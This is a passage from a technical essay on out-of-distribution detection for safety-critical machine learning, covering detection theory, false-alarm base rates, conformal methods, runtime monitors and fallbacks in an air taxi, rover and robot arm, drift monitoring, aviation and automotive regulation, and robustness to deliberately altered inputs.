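Distance scores have the best theoretical support when a known gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than *τ* away from every familiar one. A detector can accept any input within *τ* of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more training examples fill in the familiar region. This detector uses a nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1. Fang and colleagues similarly find that nearest-neighbour detection works for far OOD inputs, given enough data and a suitably bounded input space.

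This guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a codebook, because a single code for two familiar groups can lie in the gap between them, as in the earlier one-code example. Using only training encodings as codes would avoid this, but a small number of them might leave much of the familiar region uncovered. The guarantee also requires a gap in the encoder's output, which feature collapse can remove.

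The limit on abrupt changes in density allows familiar and unfamiliar inputs to be closer together. Suppose familiar inputs on a line end at 0, unfamiliar ones begin there, and the density of the unfamiliar ones can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance. At a distance of 0.1, their density is at most 0.1, so at most 0.5% of them lie between 0 and 0.1. A detector that accepts inputs up to 0.1 beyond the familiar region would miss only those. The engineer also has to know this limit in advance.

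Fang and colleagues prove another positive result for a bounded input space with a finite number of possible familiar distributions. In this setting, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can be nearly optimal for both the familiar data and every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. To check this condition, an engineer would have to know the possible unfamiliar distributions.

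Fang and colleagues conclude from these results that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and they call the theory of near OOD detection an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri are more hopeful. They point out that the theorems consider the worst case, in which an adversary effectively picks the distributions, and suggest that typical cases may be easier. That would help explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for a safety-relevant system, which may face atypical cases.

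### Adding an "unknown" class

An engineer could instead collect some unfamiliar inputs and train the classifier to put them in an extra class. The cat-dog classifier would get a third logit for "anything else", so its probabilities for cat and dog would no longer have to sum to one.

Li and colleagues tested this with a network that had two familiar classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class of cups and skyscrapers. They tested the network on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes and used a language model to measure how similar each class name was to the names used in training. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

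The result fits the theory, because examples from one unfamiliar distribution add information about that distribution but not necessarily about others. An extra class can still help with a recurring problem, such as selfies sent to a food classifier. Li and colleagues consider it the most natural way to correct a classifier that has no "none of these" option, but only if the examples represent the inputs the system will receive. They give self-driving cars as an example where this is often unrealistic, because the unfamiliar situations keep changing.

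### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

An alarm can meet its guaranteed false-alarm rate and still be wrong almost every time it goes off. Suppose a system receives one million inputs, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. The alarm flags 5% of familiar inputs and misses 60% of unfamiliar ones, roughly as confidence scores did for ImageNet classifiers. It catches 400 unfamiliar inputs and raises 49,950 false alarms, so only 0.8% of its alarms are correct.

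In general, if a share *π* of inputs is unfamiliar, and the alarm flags a share *c* of these and a share *f* of the familiar ones, the share of alarms that are real is

*πc* / (*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Catching more unfamiliar inputs barely changes this result. Even a detector that caught all 1,000 would raise 49,950 false alarms, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, but the same detector would then miss more unfamiliar inputs.

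The next table shows this trade-off for two detectors, assuming that familiar and unfamiliar scores follow bell curves of equal width. The weaker one is the detector in the example, which would have an AUROC of about 0.84. The stronger one has an AUROC of 0.986, the same as DAB's on house numbers.

| Familiar inputs flagged | False alarms | Caught by weaker detector | Share of its alarms that are real | Caught by stronger detector | Share of its alarms that are real |
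|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 400 | 0.8% | 928 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 175 | 1.7% | 783 | 7.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 45 | 4.3% | 507 | 34% |

With a strict threshold, the stronger detector raises alarms worth checking but misses about half of the unfamiliar inputs. No threshold works well for the weaker detector. The figures in the bottom row are rough because they depend on the extreme ends of the bell curves, where real distances are most likely to differ from the curves.

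*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar effect for detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, about 87% of the alerts from an ensemble of detectors would be false, compared with 43% for a single detector that had about a ninth of the ensemble's false-positive rate.

Benchmarks can hide the problem because a large share of their inputs are unfamiliar. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one unfamiliar input for every five familiar ones in its tests. At that ratio, the weaker detector would catch 400 of 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and raise 250 false alarms among 5,000 familiar ones, so 62% of its alarms would be real.

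Conformal p-values can also be used to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this on average. For a batch of *m* inputs, the procedure sorts the p-values and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the acceptable share of false alarms. It then flags the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values.

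This makes the alarms more trustworthy by raising far fewer of them. Under the same bell-curve assumption and with *q* = 10%, the stronger detector would catch only about 150 of the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs in the million, and the weaker one almost none. The p-value threshold would be about 0.000016, which requires more than 60,000 calibration inputs.

Knowing where unfamiliar inputs tend to occur can help find more of them at the same false discovery rate. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, give the example of cyberattacks that cluster at certain hours. Their method divides each p-value by a weight that is larger at times or places where unfamiliar inputs seem more common. Because this breaks the usual exchangeability, the method pairs every new input with a known familiar one and gives both the same weight. If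 the new input is also familiar, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the smaller weighted p-value. The number of pairs in which the known familiar input has the smaller value therefore indicates how many false alarms to expect. For example, suppose that among the pairs whose smaller value falls below some threshold, that value belongs to the new input in 40 pairs and to the known familiar input in three. The estimated share of false alarms is then (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. The method needs as many additional familiar inputs as there are inputs to test, and the weights help only if unfamiliar inputs cluster.

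## What does a safety-relevant system need besides the score?

A threshold only sorts inputs into flagged and accepted, even when it has a proven limit on false alarms. The surrounding system has to handle a flagged input safely, and its operators have to find out later whether the alarm was right.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of such a system at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In the scenario, an air taxi prepares to land while a neural network searches images from an onboard camera for people on the landing site. The aircraft aborts the landing if the network finds someone, and may fly to another site. If the network misses someone, the aircraft could land on them, so a monitor checks whether the network is working under suitable conditions. The flight tests used an unmanned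 demonstrator aircraft, with puppets in place of people.

### From an alarm to an action

The monitor checks whether the aircraft's altitude, speed, camera angle and location are within set limits. The aircraft may fly at up to 100 metres, but the network is limited to altitudes of 20 to 50 metres because people take up fewer pixels from higher up. The monitor also compares each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and edges with fixed limits and with the training images. Torens and colleagues conclude from the flights that this kind of monitoring can support both safety and performance.

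None of these checks uses the network's features, so feature collapse can't affect them. But they could miss a person under a large umbrella, who might look unlike anyone in the training images even though the picture has ordinary brightness and edges. A codebook distance could catch some such cases, which is a reason to use it alongside the simpler checks.

After an alarm, a program that names food in photographs can decline to answer, but an aircraft about to land must either continue or turn away. Torens and colleagues build on an engineering standard for run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex function and a switch transfers control to a simpler recovery function when something goes wrong. The recovery function has to be safe in the conditions that set off the alarm. For example, aborting a landing is safe only if the aircraft has enough energy to reach another site.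 If fog caused the alarm, that site may be foggy too.

### Fallbacks in a rover and a robot arm

A fallback can be safe and still make the system useless. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, show this with a simulated lunar rover. Its classifier learned to recognise terrain such as craters and smooth ground, and then met astronauts and ladders that were absent from its training images. Their score combines confidence with familiarity:

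chance of a correct prediction ≥ (chance if the input is familiar) × (chance that it is familiar)

If softmax gives 95% but the image has only a 10% chance of being familiar, the bound is 9.5%. The familiarity estimate comes from an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A second version of the score estimates familiarity for each region of the image by hiding the region and measuring how well a network fills it in.

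The researchers ran 50 trials with each controller. The simplest fallback was to back up a little and turn. The more elaborate one discarded any planned path that crossed a region with a low score.

| What the rover scores | Response to a low score | Trials with a collision | Trials reaching the goal in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 70% | 62% |
| Whole image | Back up and turn | 4% | 10% |
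| Regions | Back up and turn | 10% | 90% |
| Whole image and regions | Back up and turn | 2% | 88% |
| Whole image and regions | Choose another path | 4% | 100% |

With a score for the whole image, the rover avoided nearly all collisions but rarely made much progress. Locating the unfamiliar object let the rover drive around it. DAB gives one distance per input, so it would produce the same behaviour as the whole-image score in the second row unless an engineer applied it to parts of the image. The difference between 2% and 4% is a single trial, which is too small to be meaningful. Some collisions remained partly because the rover had no memory of obstacles that had left its camera's view, which no score for the current image can fix.

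Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested a fallback on a real robot arm that was learning by trial and error to plug in a USB connector. Before each movement, a network called a safety critic estimates the risk of a future safety violation, such as excessive force. It also estimates its own epistemic uncertainty about that risk as

*β* / (*ν*(*α* − 1))

where the network outputs all three quantities. *ν* represents the amount of evidence behind the risk estimate, and *α* and *β* describe how noisy the data are. For example, if *α* = 3 and *β* = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 when *ν* = 1 and 0.125 when *ν* = 4. In the USB task, the robot rejected a movement if the uncertainty was at least 0.45 or the risk at least 0.65. A recovery policy, which had learned from 200 human demonstrations of backing out of trouble, then took over until the proposed movements were acceptable again.

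The table gives averages over three training sessions of three hours each.

| When the recovery policy takes over | Unsafe events per session | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 56 | 71% |
| High risk, from an ordinary critic | 35 | 68% |
| High risk, from the new critic | 32 | 66% |
| High risk or high uncertainty, from the new critic | 15 | 83% |

Adding uncertainty halved the number of unsafe events, with the same critic and recovery policy. This is good evidence that a warning about unfamiliarity can make a physical system safer, although the score here isn't a distance from a codebook. But uncertainty was useful only when combined with risk. Across this task and two simulated ones, intervening on uncertainty alone led to about 11% more unsafe events than intervening on risk alone.

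The critic also got worse when conditions changed, catching 82% of unsafe runs under familiar conditions but only 57% when the researchers added distracting objects or rearranged the cables. Shithil and Liu say their method guarantees nothing, because both the critic and the recovery policy learned from limited data. The recovery policy may have had no more training for an unfamiliar situation than the policy it replaces.

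### Reviewers, records and retraining

The robot arm chooses ten movements per second, so no person could approve each one. A person can review an action beforehand only if the system can wait, as when a doctor looks at a scan that a classifier left unlabeled. Otherwise, people can only review alarms afterwards.

The system also needs enough people to review its alarms. Suppose it receives 1,000 inputs a day, nearly all of them familiar, and flags 5% of the familiar ones. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the 50 daily alarms take more than eight hours, which is a full-time job. On a foggy day the system might flag 200 inputs, which would take four people to review. A team staffed for the average day will fall behind on the days when alarms are most likely to be real. The backlog also puts pressure on operators to raise the threshold, which reduces the number of alarms but misses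 more unfamiliar inputs.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention, since most alarms are false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. They need a way to answer "none of these". Withholding the classifier's prediction until they have given their own may also help, because a reviewer who sees "dog, 95%" beside a blurry picture could easily agree with the label.

Each record should contain the input, its score, the threshold, the versions of the network and codebook, what the system did and what the reviewer decided. Without the version numbers, nobody can compare scores from before and after an update.

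A log of alarms doesn't record misses, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the accepted inputs. Suppose they check 50 of the day's 950 accepted inputs and find one that is unfamiliar. This suggests about 19 misses that day, but the estimate is very rough because the sample is so small. Even if they find none, there could still be 50. These checks take a lot of work, but they are the only direct evidence of how many unfamiliar inputs get through.

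The engineer can add confirmed alarms to the training data. If reviewers keep finding the same new object, the engineer can add a class for it. If they keep finding harmless changes, such as a new camera's colours, the engineer can add those images with their correct labels. Retraining the encoder changes the encodings, so the engineer has to refit the codebook, set a new threshold on fresh familiar data and repeat the earlier tests.

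### Drift that no single input reveals

An alarm that checks inputs one at a time can miss a gradual change. A camera lens that slowly gets dirty may never produce an image that looks unusual by itself, but the distances as a group will gradually rise.

In the system with 1,000 inputs a day, the number of false alarms varies around 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so a day with 60 alarms is unremarkable. But 60 alarms a day for a 30-day month add up to 1,800 instead of the expected 1,500. That excess is about eight standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance.

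A cumulative sum can detect this without waiting for the end of the month. Each day, the operator subtracts an allowance, here 55, from the number of alarms and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it would become negative. With daily counts of 48, 61, 58, 63 and 62, the totals are 0, 6, 9, 17 and 24. If the limit is 20, the drift alarm goes off on the fifth day, even though no single count was two standard deviations above normal.

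These calculations assume that inputs are independent. Consecutive images from one camera aren't, so real counts vary more. The operator should therefore set the limit from a long record of normal operation. A change in the mix of familiar inputs can also set off the drift alarm.

Monitoring the stream doesn't replace checking each input, because one aeroplane among a thousand pictures of cats and dogs has almost no effect on the daily count. It also misses some important changes. If a factory adopts a stricter standard for its welds, the recordings of current and voltage look the same as before, so their distances don't change, but some of the classifier's "satisfactory" labels are now wrong. Detecting these errors requires newly labelled examples.

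Automatic retraining can hide drift. If a codebook is retrained every week on recent inputs, images from a dirty lens become part of the familiar data, and their distances from the codebook stay small however bad the images get. Keeping the original codebook as a fixed reference avoids this. In Hahn and colleagues' welding study, alarms triggered retraining, but each time on newly labelled welds.

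### What regulators ask for

The most detailed expectations come from aviation. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning for systems that assist people or work with them. It introduces the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a component is designed to work. The domain includes the range and distribution of each operating parameter and the dependencies between parameters. For example, the maximum height for detecting people might be 50 metres in sunshine but 30 metres at dusk.

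Torens and colleagues read the paper's objectives as requiring a system to supervise both this domain and out-of-distribution inputs. A conference poster by Torens and Gupta (2025) also lists mandatory supervision of environmental conditions and a check that they match the training distribution. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report on neural networks by EASA and the company Daedalean, covers out-of-distribution detection as part of its safety assessment, using a system for spotting other aircraft as its example. The concept paper isn't law, however, and describes itself as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance.

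The objectives also concern testing before use. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) state in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that developers must demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain, with no critical gaps. This is hard even with simple parameters. If an engineer divides each of four parameters into ten ranges, there are 10,000 combinations to cover, and with ten parameters there are ten billion. A codebook can't supply this evidence, because it summarises the data the engineer collected and contains no record of what is missing.

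Developers largely decide how to meet the objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system into requirements for its neural networks. An engineer therefore has to derive an acceptable AUROC or miss rate from the system's safety assessment rather than look one up in EASA's guidance.

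EASA is preparing formal rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper in June, with comments due by August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that the robot arm used, and operations in which the human user may be absent, which require a fallback that works without human help.

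In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) listed questions for regulators to ask developers. Several bear directly on unfamiliar inputs:

- What are the boundaries of the system's intended use, and what should it not be used for?
- Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions?
- Is the expected human role realistic when something goes wrong?
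- How will the operator detect and manage data drift and declining performance after deployment?

The agency adds that having a human "in the loop" is not enough alone, because operators may trust a system too much or too little. It wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. A tool may need no separate approval if someone independently checks all its output.

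For cars, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It addresses unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle in mass-produced road vehicles that use AI, including behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs. ISO describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue convincingly that there is no unreasonable risk. The document focuses on machine learning in general, not on particular methods such as deep neural networks. In a draft from August 2024, ISO also planned a section on metrics, measurements and threshold design.

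All About Industries' trade article *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* says that clause 14 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring safety after sale by collecting field data, detecting anomalies and controlling software updates. A codebook distance could be one way to detect anomalies. But because the document covers the whole vehicle, a high AUROC would be only a small part of the argument. The manufacturer would also have to show what the car does after an alarm and what happens when the detector misses an anomaly.

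### Certifying a network and its monitor together

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes a more specific set of tests. The thesis surveys several industries and notes that a medical device that uses machine learning to make screening decisions by itself was approved in 2018, though it didn't use deep learning. It also lists the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, among the agencies that had begun to work on certifying deep learning. But in 2022 it wasn't clear which methods were both practical and good enough to meet strict safety standards.

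Valentin's framework has two parts. First, the network should be safe by design, meaning its internal features should correspond to quantities people can name and check. In the main example, a network estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image, and the relevant quantities are the aircraft's sideways offset and its angle to the centre line. The time of day and the runway's appearance should not affect the estimates. The second part is error detection while the system runs, which covers uncertainty, out-of-distribution inputs, feature collapse and deliberate attacks.

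The framework includes tests written as short programs, so that two people checking the same model do the same thing. One test leaves part of the data out of training, then checks that the features of the omitted data don't collapse onto those of the rest. For a codebook, an engineer could leave out all images taken at dusk, train the encoder and codebook on the remaining images, and count how many dusk images land close to a code. This tests the actual network, which a published benchmark can't do, though it provides little evidence about kinds of input that nobody has collected.

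Another test leaves some combinations of familiar features out of the training data. Suppose the data include wet runways by day and dry runways at night, but no wet runways at night. Valentin asks whether an image of a wet runway at night should count as out-of-distribution if the network handles it well. The answer depends on what the alarm is for. An operator who wants to avoid errors would accept the image, while a regulator who wants evidence of coverage might want to know that such images occur.

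### Deliberately altered inputs

Someone who deliberately alters an input can defeat these scores, either by making an unfamiliar input look familiar or by causing false alarms. More robust detectors exist, but they are still weak against strong alterations.

ROSS, from Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, works with an already trained network. It makes 25 slightly noisy copies of an input, scores each one and takes the median. If the median looks familiar enough, the input gets a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores agree closely. The part of the median above the cut-off for "familiar enough" is multiplied by

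1 + 0.05 / spread

so a spread of 0.01 multiplies it by 6 and a spread of 0.1 by only 1.5. The idea is that scores for familiar inputs change little when the input changes slightly.

In the hardest test with CIFAR-10, the earlier detectors had AUROCs of 0.20 or less, well below chance, and the best version of ROSS reached 0.59. With CIFAR-100, the best result against the strongest alterations was only 0.45. An alarm with these AUROCs would be almost useless, even though the improvement over earlier methods is large. ROSS also needs 25 passes through the network for each input, so it loses the main advantage that methods like DAB have over ensembles. Adding more noise makes ROSS more robust but worse on unaltered images.

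*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) instead trains the classifier on altered images, both familiar and unfamiliar. Its AUROC was on average 3.15 points higher than the next best method's on unaltered images and 7.07 points higher on altered ones. Training for robustness often makes a detector worse on unaltered images, so an improvement on both is encouraging. However, the method needs unfamiliar images for training and can't be added to a network that has already been trained.

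Neither study tested a learned codebook. An engineer who expects deliberate attacks should assume that a codebook distance is vulnerable until someone shows otherwise, and should include checks that don't depend on the image.

### One layer of protection or false assurance?

A score that misses some unfamiliar inputs can still be useful because other layers can catch them. Suppose a distance alarm and a confidence alarm each miss 40% of unfamiliar inputs. If their misses were independent, only 16% would get past both, but if they miss the same inputs, 40% still get through. Two scores from one encoder are likely to share many misses, because an input whose features look like a dog's can get past both. The air taxi's altitude check uses different information, so it is more likely to fail at different times. The robot arm's results also support this argument, since combining risk with uncertainty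 worked better than either alone.

The argument against adding an alarm is that people behave differently when they have one. They may assume a prediction is right when the alarm doesn't go off, and they may use the system in places they would otherwise have considered too risky. Suppose a system receives 10 unfamiliar inputs a day and a new alarm catches 60% of them, so 4 get through instead of 10. If the owner then extends the system to night-time use and it receives 30 a day, the alarm still catches 60%, but 12 get through, so the system is less safe than it was without the alarm.

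So the benefit depends on whether the alarm is an extra precaution or a reason to skip other evidence. Run-time assurance deliberately uses a monitor in something close to the second way. Torens and colleagues explain that it offers another route to certification for a complex function that engineers can't prove safe in advance, because they can base part of the proof on the monitor and the recovery function. This makes sense if those two parts are simple enough to verify, as a limit on altitude is. A codebook and its encoder are also trained, so an engineer who relies on them to monitor a neural network has a second learned component to prove safe.
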